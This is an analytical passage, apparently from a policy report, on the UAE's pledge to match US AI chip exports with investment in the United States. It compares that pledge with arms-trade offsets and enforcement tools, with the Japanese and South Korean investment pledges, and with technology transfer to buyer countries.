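The $1 trillion may include things that aren't investments. *Celebrating the UAE-US partnership*, a promotional page from UAE USA United, describes a "$1 trillion economic relationship" made up of direct investments and "significant purchases of products and services". The number in the Federal Register may come from this figure, with the word "relationship" dropped. Purchases alone would be unlikely to reach $1 trillion, since total trade between the two countries was a record $39 billion or so in 2025, and 25 years at that rate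 would fall just short. Without a breakdown from either government, outsiders can't tell how much of the figure is shares, bonds, trade or promises.

Qatar shows the same contrast. SelectUSA (2026) gives a stock of $4.0 billion for Qatari direct investment in the United States and a flow of $13 million in 2025, the year the two countries announced their $1.2 trillion economic partnership. The small flow doesn't prove that Qatar is ignoring the partnership, because a sovereign fund can invest billions of dollars in small stakes without affecting this statistic.

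### What counts towards the $1.4 trillion

Spread evenly over ten years, the UAE's pledge comes to $140 billion a year. That is about 135 times the measured flow of direct investment in 2025, but the ratio overstates the shortfall because the pledge covers much more than direct investment. *Delivering on Promises* (2026), a summary of the first year by the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, a trade group that promotes these deals, describes the framework as covering both investment in the United States and purchases from it. The White House has also blurred the two, describing an order for Boeing aircraft as a $14.5 billion commitment by the Emirati airline Etihad "to invest in" 28 planes.

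An aircraft order is a sale. The airline flies the planes from Abu Dhabi and owns nothing in the United States as a result, though the order supports American factory jobs and in that respect may do more for the country than the purchase of an office tower. Some of the other deals are even further from inward investment. Those that the White House announced in May 2025 included a $60 billion partnership between American oil companies and the Emirati national oil company to expand production in the UAE.

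The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council counts more than $100 billion of announced investments, purchases and other deals in the first year. Its list includes $14.5 billion of aircraft for Etihad, $38 billion for Emirates and $13 billion for Flydubai. If all three orders are in the total, they account for $65.5 billion, or up to two-thirds of it. The remainder is still large, but it includes commitments that companies will pay out over several years.

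In June 2026 the Emirati official in charge of the framework reviewed its progress with Commerce Secretary Lutnick. UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) reported that the UAE was "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets", but gave neither the targets nor the amount invested. The statement could be true even if spending is well below $140 billion a year, because a ten-year programme may start slowly. It may also rest on deals that the public list omits. Of the four quantities, only the headline pledge has been published. The credited value is unpublished, and there is no official figure for the money spent or how much of it is new.

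The chip match looks rather small next to a pledge of this size. If the UAE imported 500,000 chips a year at $40,000 each, including each chip's share of the server, a dollar-for-dollar match would require $20 billion a year, a seventh of the annual investment the pledge implies. If the two governments let the same investment count towards both, and the UAE meant to keep its pledge, the match would not require it to invest any more. At most, the match would shift some of the money towards data centres.

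### What MGX and G42 have bought

The UAE Embassy credits MGX and G42 with leading most of the Emirati AI projects in the United States. The named investments are a better guide than the totals to how much of the investment is additional. The relevant date for judging this is May 2025, when the two governments agreed on the match, or perhaps March 2025, when the UAE made its general pledge.

| Investment | When it began | What the money buys |
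|---|---|---|
| AI Infrastructure Partnership, with BlackRock and Microsoft | 2024 | Data centres and their energy supply |
| OpenAI, xAI and Databricks | 2024, with later additions | Shares in AI and software companies |
| Altera, with Silver Lake | Intel agreed to sell in April 2025 | 51% of an existing chip business |
| Aligned Data Centers, through the partnership | October 2025 | An existing company valued at about $40 billion |
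| TikTok's US business | Completed in January 2026 | 15% of an existing business |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Shares in an AI company |
| Core42's Cerebras clusters | G42's first was in 2023 | Computing systems in several states |
| Core42's Buffalo cluster | In operation by May 2026 | Nvidia and AMD computing systems |

All but the last two rows are MGX investments. The largest, an infrastructure partnership, is the clearest case of a project that existed before the deal. MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and the fund manager Global Infrastructure Partners launched it in September 2024 and hoped to raise up to $100 billion, including borrowed money. In March 2025 they renamed it and brought in Nvidia and xAI. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council (2025) listed it among the plans that Emirati companies had announced "as part of the new framework". The later additions may well have been new, but the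 original partnership was six months old when it was counted toward the pledge, much as an arms buyer might accept a banked credit.

MGX had also joined Stargate, OpenAI's plan to build up to $500 billion of American data centres, when its backers announced the plan at the White House in January 2025. MGX already owned shares in OpenAI, xAI and Databricks. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council itself refers to "continued investments" in these companies. Any shares that MGX bought after May 2025 could in principle be additional, but MGX had backed OpenAI in 2024 and had little need of a chip agreement to stay interested as the company grew.

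Anthropic is the only AI company on the council's list that MGX first invested in after the agreement. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC helped lead the same funding round, although Singapore had no matching obligation. Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership. If funds with nothing to gain from chip licences were making the same investments, MGX would probably have made them even without the agreement.

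The money for Altera went to Intel, which had agreed to sell the stake to the investment firm Silver Lake a month before the UAE deal. The cash was useful to Intel, but MGX's share of the purchase did not create the business, and the sale does not appear to have depended on it. TikTok's US business came up for sale because American law required its Chinese owner to give up control. Both deals brought foreign money into the United States without adding to its data centres, and both made commercial sense without the AI agreement.

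Aligned is harder to classify. MGX and its partners agreed to buy the company after the match took effect, and it builds data centres, which is what the match is about. But they used a partnership that predated the agreement, and the purchase price went to Aligned's previous owners. The new investment is whatever the consortium spends on expansion beyond what those owners, or another buyer, would have spent.

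The Aligned purchase also shows how a matching deal could include an unannounced multiplier. At the time of the purchase, Aligned had about 5 gigawatts of capacity in operation or planned, which is also the planned size of the whole campus in Abu Dhabi. If a part-owner may count a company's entire capacity towards the UAE's promise to match its own data centres, this one purchase could cover the whole campus. If MGX had provided a fifth of the equity, an invented figure, counting all of Aligned's capacity would have the same effect as a multiplier of 5, while counting only MGX's share would give it credit for 1 gigawatt. The public terms of the agreement don't specify which method applies.

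G42's projects are smaller but more tangible, because they consist of computers installed in the United States. Its subsidiary Core42 has systems from the chip company Cerebras in four states, and a newer cluster of Nvidia and AMD chips in Buffalo, New York. G42 and Cerebras began building their American systems in 2023, when Washington was pressing G42 to cut its ties with China and no investment match existed. The Buffalo cluster began operating after the agreement, so it is more likely to count as new investment. But large computing projects take a long time to plan, and this one may have been under way before May 2025.

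Other Emirati investors have made similar deals. The asset-management arm of state-owned Mubadala jointly led a $1.375 billion funding round for Crusoe, an American company that builds data centres. The money went to the company instead of to departing shareholders, so it could pay directly for construction. But Mubadala had already invested in Crusoe in 2022, and the $1.375 billion includes other investors' money. Press releases usually give the total for a deal, so adding them up overstates how much the UAE has invested.

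### The case that the deal brought in new money

The argument so far may understate the agreement's effect. MGX's interest in American AI companies before May 2025 doesn't show that it would have invested as much, as soon or in the same kind of asset without the agreement. An obligation can lead a fund to invest more in companies it would have chosen anyway.

MGX could also invest elsewhere. In February 2025 the UAE agreed to finance an AI data-centre campus in France costing between €30 billion and €50 billion. MGX has limited staff to examine deals and limited cash in any given year, so a rule that gives extra chips for each dollar invested in Texas, and none for a dollar invested near Paris, should shift some money to Texas. The investor gives up little by making this shift, so an official should find it fairly easy to obtain.

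The timing of the licences gave the UAE a reason to hurry. The October 2025 approvals followed concrete Emirati investment plans, but G42 had to wait longer than the American companies and didn't receive its first chips until 2026. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council says the UAE's ambassador announced the first delivery in early May, whereas Combs's *US to 'significantly upgrade' UAE's export status in recognition of defence partnership* dates it to June. In the months before that delivery, MGX had agreed to buy stakes in Aligned, TikTok's US business and Anthropic. A government that wants a licence and doesn't know what will satisfy the other side may well invest more, and sooner, than it had planned.

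Emirati investors also kept buying during the war with Iran. The business council counts ten new commercial agreements in the first months of 2026, most of them in March and April. A government facing a war nearby might have preferred to keep its cash at home, so the purchases suggest that the commitment to Washington had some effect. But the council's main examples are an investment manager, a group of gas pipelines and a plastics producer with American operations. These purchases may be additional to what the UAE would otherwise have invested in the United States, but none is the matching data centre that the chip agreement calls for.

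The direct investment statistics cannot yet show how much of the investment is new. Direct investment in 2025 was low, but most of it came before the October licences. The 2026 figures may not show it either, because MGX could meet its entire obligation through small shareholdings and outside funds that these statistics leave out. A better test would compare investment in American AI by Abu Dhabi's funds with that of funds from Singapore, Norway or Kuwait, before and after May 2025. If they all doubled their investment, the matching obligation probably changed little. If Abu Dhabi's funds quadrupled theirs while the others doubled, about half of the Emirati total would look additional. The test would need the date and size of each stake, which the funds rarely publish.

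Until someone can run it, the named deals are the best guide. Most of the large ones began before the agreement or attracted investors with no interest in chip licences, so the additional share seems more likely to be well below half than above it. It could be higher for data centres that an Emirati company builds or finances itself, and it is probably close to zero for shares in the best-known AI companies, which had many other buyers. A separate question is whether the new data centres would add to American AI capability or just take land and electricity from others. An American official who wanted more new investment from the match could stop giving credit for existing shares and for projects announced before the agreement, though the total in the press release would then be smaller.

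## How investment promises are enforced

Rules about what counts towards a match matter only if the investor has to meet it. In an arms deal, the weapons usually arrive within a few years, while the offset obligation can run for ten. Once the government has taken delivery and paid, the seller has little commercial reason to complete its offsets quickly. If the seller had to finish them first, it would worry that the government might then cancel the purchase or ask for more. Whichever side performs first depends on the other's good faith, unless the contract makes delay expensive.

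### The tools in an offset contract

Milestones divide an obligation into stages. In the invented aircraft sale, with its $1 billion obligation, the manufacturer might owe $300 million of credits by the end of year three, so officials would notice a problem long before year ten. A seller that falls short pays a penalty, set as a percentage of the shortfall. With a performance bond, a bank promises to pay if the seller doesn't, which spares the government from suing a foreign company. The government can also exclude a seller that defaults from later tenders and send independent auditors to check that the claimed work took place.

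A seller that cares only about money will deliver if

c < p × q + f

where c is the cost of fulfilling one dollar of the obligation, p is the penalty per missing dollar, q is the chance that the government collects it, and f is the future business the seller would lose per missing dollar.

The hypothetical manufacturer fell $120 million short of its offset obligation. An ordinary offset costs the seller roughly 16 cents per dollar of obligation, so the missing work would have cost $19.2 million. A 10% penalty on the shortfall would be only $12 million, so the manufacturer would save $7.2 million by defaulting, even if it paid the penalty in full. A performance bond wouldn't change that, because it makes payment more certain but doesn't increase the amount. Barring the seller from future contracts could, if it wants the next one. But a government can hardly bar the maker of a fighter its air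 force already flies, because the government will need spare parts for decades.

### India's uncollected penalties

India's public auditor has published unusually detailed evidence on offsets. Under the country's policy, foreign arms suppliers must spend at least 30% of the contract value in India, according to The Free Press Journal. The auditor's report of September 2020 covered 46 offset contracts, which Janes valued at about $9 billion. ThePrint gives the amounts that suppliers owed, claimed and got accepted by December 2018, in crore (a crore is 10 million rupees):

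| | Rs crore | Share of amount due |
|---|---|---|
| Due | 19,223 | 100% |
| Claimed by suppliers | 11,396 | 59% |
| Accepted by the defence ministry | 5,457 | 28% |

The 28% probably understates how much suppliers did. The ministry rejected most of the other claims because they broke the contract or the procurement rules, but some of the work behind them may have been real. Suppliers had not filed claims for the remaining 41%, however.

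Suppliers tended to leave the larger contracts unfinished. NewsClick reports that 19 contracts were due by 2018 and that suppliers claimed to have finished ten, which made up only 19% of the total value. The other nine were on average almost five times as large.

By May 2019, India had collected less than Rs 3 crore, or 0.45%, of the Rs 660 crore in penalties it had imposed on foreign vendors (Baruah 2020, *In 6 years, just 0.45% fine recovered from foreign vendors*). One reason may be that the ministry held little security. According to NewsClick, the offset contract for the French Rafale fighter had no bank guarantee, and in other contracts the guarantee was smaller than the obligation. Even full payment might not have changed suppliers' behaviour much, because the penalties came to about 8% of the value of the work for which they had filed no claim, while fulfilling an ordinary offset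 might cost them 16% of its value.

India may be an unusually bad case, but the American credit totals don't give a delivery rate to compare it with. American data on penalties are even harder to find. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its reporting rules in 2009, it proposed collecting more detail on penalties for non-performance, and commenters stressed the need to protect firms' confidential business information. Because individual reports stay confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a late supplier paid a penalty or got an extension. An extension suits both sides, since the supplier saves money and the ministry doesn't have to admit that the offset failed. A low number of penalties is therefore weak evidence that suppliers deliver.

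### Licensing chips in batches

Washington can hold back the product, which a government waiting for offsets cannot do. Suppose a company wants $10 billion of chips in five equal batches. The chips are worth 30% more to the company than they cost, and the matching investment imposes a burden of 13.4% of their price. If all the chips arrive at once, the company can save $1.34 billion by never making the investment.

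Now suppose Washington won't license a batch until it has seen the investment for the previous one. If the company skipped the first matching investment, it would save $268 million but lose the next four batches, each worth $332 million to it after the burden, for a total loss of about $1.3 billion. This arrangement is weakest for the last batch, because Washington has no later batch to withhold. Washington could ask for the final investment in advance, or rely on the company wanting newer chips in a few years.

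Delivering chips in batches also makes the buyer vulnerable, because a company with a half-filled data centre can't easily refuse if Washington raises the match ratio before the third batch. And the threat to stop deliveries works only if officials are willing to carry it out, which would hurt Nvidia and the American cloud companies waiting for the chips.

### The sequence in the UAE

The public record of the UAE deal has dates for both sides of the exchange but few amounts:

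| Date | Chips | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The two governments agree on the Abu Dhabi campus | The UAE promises to match it |
| October 2025 | First licences, for American companies only | Concrete plans for a matching sum; MGX and its partners agree to buy Aligned |
| November 2025 | G42 may buy up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent | No investment term announced |
| January–February 2026 | No new approval announced | MGX invests in TikTok's US business and Anthropic |
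| May or June 2026 | G42 receives its first chips | The UAE reports that it is ahead of its unpublished targets |
| July 2026 | Listed recipients no longer need licences | The UAE reaffirms its commitments |

This order of events is consistent with batch-by-batch enforcement, but only the October step is supported by an official's statement. Even in that step, Washington accepted investment plans, so chips could ship before any money arrived. G42's longer wait may have been due more to American officials' doubts about security.

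The change in July 2026 weakened the government's leverage. An official who is unhappy with the pace of investment can quietly delay a licence application without provoking a dispute. But to stop shipments to a listed recipient, the government would have to change a published rule and openly penalise a military partner. The penalty might also fall on the wrong company, because Washington planned for American firms to receive four-fifths of the chips. Removing Microsoft or Oracle from the list would punish them for an Emirati fund's delay.

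The US government has more leverage over G42 and Core42, which must become American companies or get a new authorisation by April 2027. The deadline gives officials a natural time to ask how much the UAE has invested. But the condition concerns the companies' nationality, and they could meet it without anyone in Abu Dhabi investing more in matching data centres.

### Security conditions and investment conditions

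The security conditions on Emirati chips are much easier to enforce than the match:

| | Security conditions | Investment match |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors | The Bureau of Industry and Security, with checks by exporters | A working group of the two governments |
| What is public | The approved recipients and the general limits on use | The commitment, but no schedule or amount invested |
| What follows a breach | Loss of access; fines or prosecution | No published penalty |

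In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues advise exporters to check that the company buying the chips and every end user are on the approved list. Some uses need a licence even when all of them are approved. Covington gives the example of training AI models for a Chinese company when the models are for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The exporter is usually an American company with a lot to lose in an American court, and the Super Micro prosecution shows that the government will bring such cases. These rules also have gaps, since inspectors visit few sites and the terms of individual licences are mostly secret. However, an Emirati fund that invests late breaks no published American rule.

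Officials also have a record of getting security concessions early. Under the Biden administration, G42 won its partnership with Microsoft largely by promising to unwind its ties with Huawei, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*.

### The Japanese pledge

The closest evidence on how the United States enforces promises of domestic investment comes from its tariff deals. In 2025 Japan pledged to invest $550 billion and South Korea $350 billion, and the United States agreed to limit its tariffs on most of their goods to 15%. The United States can enforce these pledges by raising the tariffs, but not by withholding shipments.

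Unlike the Emirati match, the Japanese pledge has published terms. The American president selects projects on the advice of a committee chaired by the commerce secretary, and Japan then has at least 45 business days to pay. The two countries split a project's income equally until Japan has recovered its money with interest, after which the United States takes 90%. Japan may refuse a project, but under the Governments of Japan and the United States' *Memorandum of Understanding*, it then gives up the interest on its investments until the United States has gained an amount equal to the money Japan withheld. Refusing a $1 billion project could therefore cost Japan $1 billion from projects it has already funded, if they earn that much. Its earlier investments work like a performance bond with a 100% penalty, which is much harsher than any penalty India managed to collect.

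The president may also raise tariffs in response. The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and leaves disputes to consultation, so these penalties depend on American control of the project companies and of import tariffs. The commerce secretary monitors Japan's progress and reports to the president, according to CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal*.

Delivery began slowly. The first projects were a gas power plant in Ohio, an oil export facility in Texas and a synthetic diamond factory in Georgia, worth a total of $36 billion. Their first loans came to only $2.2 billion, with more to follow as the work advanced (*JBIC, Commercial Banks to Lend 2.2 B. Dollars for U.S. Investment*). The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) provided a third of the money. JBIC and private banks agreed to lend $1.885 billion for the Ohio plant (JBIC,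 2026). In August, lenders agreed to provide another $4.6 billion for gas plants in Pennsylvania and Texas (Adnkronos, *JBIC, 2 American Banks to Lend 4.6 B. Dollars for U.S. Projects*, 2026).

With the oil project, these loans come to about $6.9 billion, or 1.3% of the pledge, when more than a quarter of the investment period had passed. The low figure doesn't mean Japan has defaulted, because Washington had selected only a fraction of the projects, and lenders to a power plant pay out as builders finish each stage. In October the chipmaker GlobalFoundries announced two New York factories with up to $21 billion of Japanese financing, so the pace may be picking up. JBIC wants to support about ¥10 trillion of investment in the United States in its next budget year, but Japan's finance ministry has questioned the size of the request (春夏冬, 2026, *対米投資のJBIC事業規模10兆円、財務省が圧縮を論点に 融資承諾は見込み総額の約8.4％*).

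Some of this money comes from American banks or replaces American public funding. Japanese banks were reluctant to lend because long-term dollars are expensive for them, according to FX168's *美日传大消息！路透：摩根大通等银行拟助力日本5500亿美元对美投资融资* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. In August, Citibank and JPMorgan Chase supplied two-thirds of the loans, with a Japanese state insurer as guarantor, so Japan carries the risk. At GlobalFoundries, Japanese financing will replace federal money that the company was due to receive for its expansion, and the federal money will go to other chip projects, according to Associated Press' *GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York* (2026). A strong penalty can make a country fund what it promised even if the investment would have happened anyway.

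### South Korea's first payment

The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025) sets out South Korea's pledge of $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion for other strategic projects. The terms resemble Japan's, but South Korea won a limit of $20 billion a year to protect its currency. At that rate, the strategic projects alone would take ten years.

On 26 January 2026 Trump threatened a 25% tariff because South Korea's National Assembly hadn't passed the bill to fund the investments. By early March its parties had agreed to hold a vote, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026), and Trump withdrew the threat. The threat probably sped up the vote, though the government wanted the bill anyway. Meanwhile the US Supreme Court had ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's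 tariffs didn't authorise them, and the administration was turning to other laws to rebuild its leverage. Threatening to withhold export licences is legally safer for Washington, because the licensing law is meant for controlling exports.

The next dispute was about the first project, a gas power plant in Encinal, Texas, meant to supply AI data centres. The project stalled in September over rising costs and ownership (Nam, 2026, *Korea's 1st US investment project stalled over unclear terms*). South Korea had reason to bargain because Washington chooses the projects while Seoul bears the losses. Washington may therefore prefer risky projects with high returns, according to the Korea Economic Institute, which represents a South Korean public research body. President Lee Jae Myung insisted on "commercially reasonable" investments. South Korean law also helped him, since a project that isn't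 commercially viable needs parliament's consent (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026, *South Korea confirms first project under $350 billion US investment pact*).

South Korea sent its first $2.4 billion on 1 October, the day after Trump announced the $22.3 billion plant. The payment was 0.7% of the full pledge and came about eleven months after the two countries settled the deal. 손 (2026) reports in *대미투자 첫 24억弗 송금…韓은 일정대로, 美 발표가 늦었다* that Seoul kept to its schedule and that the American announcement was late.

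American pressure on South Korea continued after the payment. Trump had also announced a $54 billion South Korean investment in an Alaskan gas pipeline, which Seoul denied having promised (Yang and Seo, 2026, *Trump announced a $54 billion energy investment from South Korea*). The official fact sheet for the announcement listed only "a plan to work together" on the pipeline. Trump nevertheless threatened to double tariffs if South Korea stayed out, and a separate American trade investigation could also raise them (Ko, 2026, *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists*).

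The threat of a penalty encourages a country to invest only if investing makes the penalty less likely. If the US government used chip licences to settle unrelated disputes, a Gulf government would have less reason to invest early and more reason to spend just enough to get the next shipment. If the US instead published a schedule for releasing a set number of chips after each completed investment, both sides would be reassured, but the US would lose the discretion that makes the licences useful in other negotiations.

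## Whether the chip buyer gains technology

A buyer's chips will go out of date in a few years, so it has to consider what it will have left afterwards. Arms buyers have long hoped that offsets would bring technology transfer, in which local people and firms learn to do things they could not do before. A matching obligation does not itself transfer technology, so the chip buyer can learn only by hosting the data centre, training its own models or owning shares in American AI companies.

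### From owning a machine to designing the next one

A country's command of a complex machine can be divided into five steps:

| Step | Fighter aircraft | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | The aircraft stand in the country's hangars | The chips stand in a local building |
| Operating | Local pilots fly them | Local staff run the chips and serve models to users |
| Maintaining | Local mechanics find faults and overhaul engines | Local engineers keep thousands of chips working together |
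| Adapting | Local firms fit a new radar or weapon | Local researchers retrain an existing model, for example in Arabic |
| Designing | Local firms develop a new aircraft | Local researchers train a leading model from scratch, or engineers design a new chip |

Countries don't always take these steps in order. In *The Gulf Rising*, a study of arms production in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, Saab (2014) placed both countries between those that adapt existing technology and those that only copy it, but found that their technicians could not maintain modern Western weapons without foreign workers. A country may export armoured vehicles while still needing foreigners to service its jets.

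Buyers have usually learned no more from offsets than how to do maintenance and make parts. Like Brauer and Dunne, Confer was unimpressed, concluding that offsets had not substantially raised the technological level of the buyers' arms industries. A common arrangement is "build-to-print" work, in which a local factory makes a part from the seller's drawings. Its workers learn to meet a demanding standard, but they don't learn why the part has that shape or how to design a better one.

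Sellers often have reasons to limit the technology they transfer. The International Trade Administration, a US agency that helps exporters, warns firms working on Emirati offsets that US regulations sometimes forbid exporting the technology the Emiratis want. Firms may also disagree with their local partners over who owns the intellectual property, and with the offset authority over what a project is worth.

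### Six arms buyers

South Korea has gone furthest. In 1991 it ordered 120 F-16 fighters from the United States. The first 12 arrived complete, Korean workers assembled the next 36 from kits, and Korean industry built the other 72 under licence. Lockheed Martin then helped Korea Aerospace Industries develop a jet trainer, the T-50, partly as an offset for the F-16s. When South Korea set out to design a full fighter, the KF-21, the United States refused in 2015 to release four important technologies, including one for the radar. Korean engineers developed their own radar, and the aircraft first flew in 2022, though it still uses American-designed engines.

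Singapore was less ambitious. It never tried to build its own fighters and still buys them from the United States. In the 1970s it bought second-hand American A-4 Skyhawks, and a state-owned firm learned to refurbish them and later fitted new engines and electronics. The firm's successor now maintains airliners for foreign customers and has sold armoured vehicles to Britain. This fits Confer's finding that countries did well when they used offsets to become specialised suppliers to the world arms industry, and rarely succeeded when they tried to produce everything themselves.

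Indonesia reached the design stage but could not afford to continue. Its state aircraft company, led by B. J. Habibie, planned to "begin at the end", starting with the assembly of foreign aircraft and working back towards research. It built Spanish transport planes under licence, designed another jointly with the Spanish manufacturer, and in 1995 flew an airliner of its own, the N-250. The company depended on public money and had few customers for the N-250. In 1998, after the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia agreed with the International Monetary Fund to stop this funding. The N-250 never entered production, and most of the workforce lost their jobs.

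Brazil started with a stronger company. In the 1970s Embraer made parts for the American F-5 fighter as an offset, and it later developed an attack aircraft with Italian firms. It applied what it learned to the regional airliners that made it a successful exporter. In 2014 Brazil ordered 36 Gripen fighters from Sweden. The deal sent hundreds of Brazilian engineers and technicians to Sweden for training and moved some assembly to Brazil. The Brazilians could learn a lot from this work because Embraer already designed aircraft.

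Jennifer Spindel's *Defense offsets and political leverage* describes how Malaysia has asked arms sellers for offset projects in green technology, healthcare and education as well as aerospace. For example, the British arms maker BAE sponsored a postgraduate programme in cyber security as part of a sale of naval guns. A 2009 study that Spindel cites found that nearly 40% of the Malaysian firms receiving offsets still relied on foreign technology, parts and machinery, and that most projects involved simple metalwork or build-to-print production. Malaysia issued its formal offset policy two years after that study, so the study cannot show whether the policy helped.

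India has concentrated on direct offsets and gives extra credit for critical technology, but it has had trouble persuading sellers that its factories are ready. Lockheed Martin offered to move F-16 production to India. The two sides disagreed over technology transfer and India's ability to build the aircraft, and by March 2023 the plan had shrunk to a memorandum with the Indian company Tata for 29 sets of fighter wings. India's reputation as an exporter had also suffered in 2015, when Ecuador grounded its Indian-made Dhruv helicopters after four of the seven crashed. India was the world's largest arms importer in 2019–2023, but Spindel notes that it was not among the 25 largest exporters.

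These histories don't show how much offsets helped. South Korea and Brazil spent public money on aerospace for decades, and both might have built aircraft industries without offsets. The histories do suggest that offsets are most useful to countries that already have firms working on similar problems. The size of the obligation seems to matter much less. India usually asks for offsets worth 30% of the contract and Malaysia for 100%, but neither has been as successful as South Korea.

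### Absorptive capacity

Absorptive capacity is economists' term for a country's ability to use knowledge from outside. It consists of trained people, firms that can employ them, and researchers who can work out why something fails. Suppose an engine maker gives a local factory complete drawings for a turbine blade, but one blade in three cracks and nobody at the factory understands the metal. The factory has to call the engine maker each time, so it cannot use the technology alone.

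Saab considered this the main obstacle to arms production in the Gulf. One estimate in the study is that industry needs up to a hundred technicians per engineer to get full results. The UAE had fewer than a million citizens, and only 13% of its university graduates took science degrees. The UAE spent 0.47% of its national income on research and development in 2011, and Saudi Arabia spent 0.08% in 2009, compared with about 2.2% in the rich countries of the OECD.

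Those figures are more than a decade old, and the UAE has since founded a university devoted to AI. AI also needs fewer people than aircraft manufacturing. A few hundred good researchers and engineers can train a large model, much of the science is public, and a rich country can hire from abroad. The shortage of local technicians is therefore less serious than it is for a fighter programme. But foreign staff can take their skills with them when they leave, so the country's own capacity grows only if they settle there or train others.

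### The network argument

Spindel argues that governments tolerate the inefficiency of offsets because they hope to gain political power. A direct offset can make the seller depend on the buyer. If the buyer makes an essential part of a weapon, it can threaten to stop supplying the part, and the seller would need time and money to find a replacement. An indirect offset makes the buyer more dependent on the seller, because the buyer relies on the seller for a factory or a training programme as well as the weapon, while the seller relies on the buyer for nothing new.

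According to Spindel, only countries with advanced manufacturing can get direct offsets, because arms firms won't trust an untested supplier with an essential part. Other countries choose indirect offsets, hoping to catch up, but that choice keeps them at the edge of the network. Over time the countries at the centre strengthen their ties with one another, and newcomers find it harder to get in.

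Germany's embargo on Saudi Arabia is the best evidence that making parts for a weapon gives a country power over its sale. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany stopped arms exports to the kingdom. Britain wanted to keep selling Eurofighters to the Saudis but could not complete the sales because German firms made some of the components. However, Germany had that role because it helped develop the Eurofighter, not because of an offset. Spindel's main offset example is South Korea, which she reports made engines for the British Lynx helicopter and could have threatened to withhold them. That threat is hypothetical, and her source for the arrangement is her own fieldwork at a London arms fair.

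The argument also doesn't clearly separate cause from effect, because advanced industries could explain why some countries both get direct offsets and have influence. A country can also lack influence and still have learned something. Malaysian graduates of the cyber security programme, for example, may be very useful to Malaysia even if no arms company depends on them.

Investment matching looks more like an indirect offset than a direct one, although the money flows the other way. The Gulf buyer relies on the United States for its chips, and now also for the safety and income of its American data centres. The American side gets money, which other investors could replace. Apart from the match, the buyer might gain influence by hosting data centres if it can offer something scarcer than money, such as a site with plenty of electricity that American cloud companies come to need.

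### What offsets did for the UAE

The UAE is a good test of these ideas because it has had an arms-offset programme since 1992, has spent heavily on weapons and wants to build an AI industry. Its offset authority, now called the Tawazun Council, required foreign arms companies to set up joint ventures and give work to Emirati firms.

Several of those firms started with repairs and went on to harder work. *The Rise of the Emirati Defense Industry* (Samaan, 2019) gives the example of Abu Dhabi Ship Building, which began in 1996 by repairing and refitting naval vessels. In the mid-2000s the Emirati navy chose it to build six corvettes. A French yard built the first, and the Emirati company built the other five at home. AMMROC, a joint venture with Lockheed Martin and the helicopter maker Sikorsky, began with aircraft maintenance and in 2019 presented an armed version of the Black Hawk helicopter.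 This was an adaptation, since other countries already flew similar versions.

Emirati firms also make parts for foreign manufacturers. Strata, an aerospace company founded by the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, produced 74,128 aircraft parts in 2022 with a workforce that was 64% Emirati, according to the Gulf Research Center. Under a 2025 agreement, another Emirati firm is meant to become the only supplier of fuel tanks for the Airbus C295 transport plane. If that happens, Airbus will depend on an Emirati factory in the way the network argument describes, though a fuel tank is easier to replace than an engine.

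*UAE Defense Industry Ambitions*, an assessment by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, reports that by 2025 the state-owned arms group EDGE employed 14,100 people and had a $12.8 billion order backlog. But much of its technology and intellectual property still came from foreign partners, and few Emirati systems had seen sustained use in combat. EDGE had also grown by buying companies abroad, so offsets do not account for all of its growth.

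The UAE's record is better than the general research on offsets would predict. Saab called offsets the largest single contribution to the Gulf's arms industries, while Samaan judged their economic output modest. Both can be right, because a country can learn a lot and still pay a very high price for it. The UAE was the world's third-largest arms importer in 2012–2016, and few countries could afford to learn this way. Even after three decades, it mostly maintains, assembles and adapts foreign designs. The Carnegie Endowment describes the UAE's industry as aiming for "good enough" products that the country's own forces can master, which may be a sensible goal for a small country.

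Some recent Emirati offsets go beyond repairs and parts. In December 2024 Emirati engineers began two years of training and joint development with the French company Naval Group, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *The Tawazun Council advances technological capabilities to enhance national naval operations*. They are working on a combat management system, the software that connects a warship's sensors and weapons. Helping to write the software should enable the engineers to change it later, which training in its use alone would not.

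### From the Offsets Group to MGX

The UAE's offset programme is also connected to its AI investments. Mubadala, which later helped to found MGX, one of the world's largest AI investors, is often said to have grown out of the UAE Offsets Group, as Tawazun was formerly called.

Dolphin Energy, which brings natural gas from Qatar to the UAE, links the Offsets Group to Mubadala. The Offsets Group represented the Abu Dhabi government early in the project, according to Zawya's *UAE Offset Group Becomes OFFSET*. In June 2002 the trade magazine MEED reported in *Oxy pays $310 million for Dolphin stake* that the Offsets Group owned 51% of the company. But Mubadala Energy's *Who We Are* lists Mubadala as the 51% shareholder that same month. The Abu Dhabi government set up Mubadala that year, with Dolphin as its first project, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *The Creation of Mubadala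 Investment Company* (2017). The Offsets Group most likely transferred its stake to Mubadala at about that time.

The claim is therefore broadly right, but Mubadala did not replace the Offsets Group, which continued under new names. Alrawi's *Tawazun Economic Council, the organisation that helped create Mubadala, Etihad Airways*, which marked the council's 25th anniversary, credits the offset body with "the initiation and development of, or direct investment in" Mubadala and several other companies. That wording leaves the body's exact role unclear. These accounts also don't show that arms companies paid for Dolphin as part of their offset obligations. Occidental, an oil company, paid $310 million for 24.5% of it.

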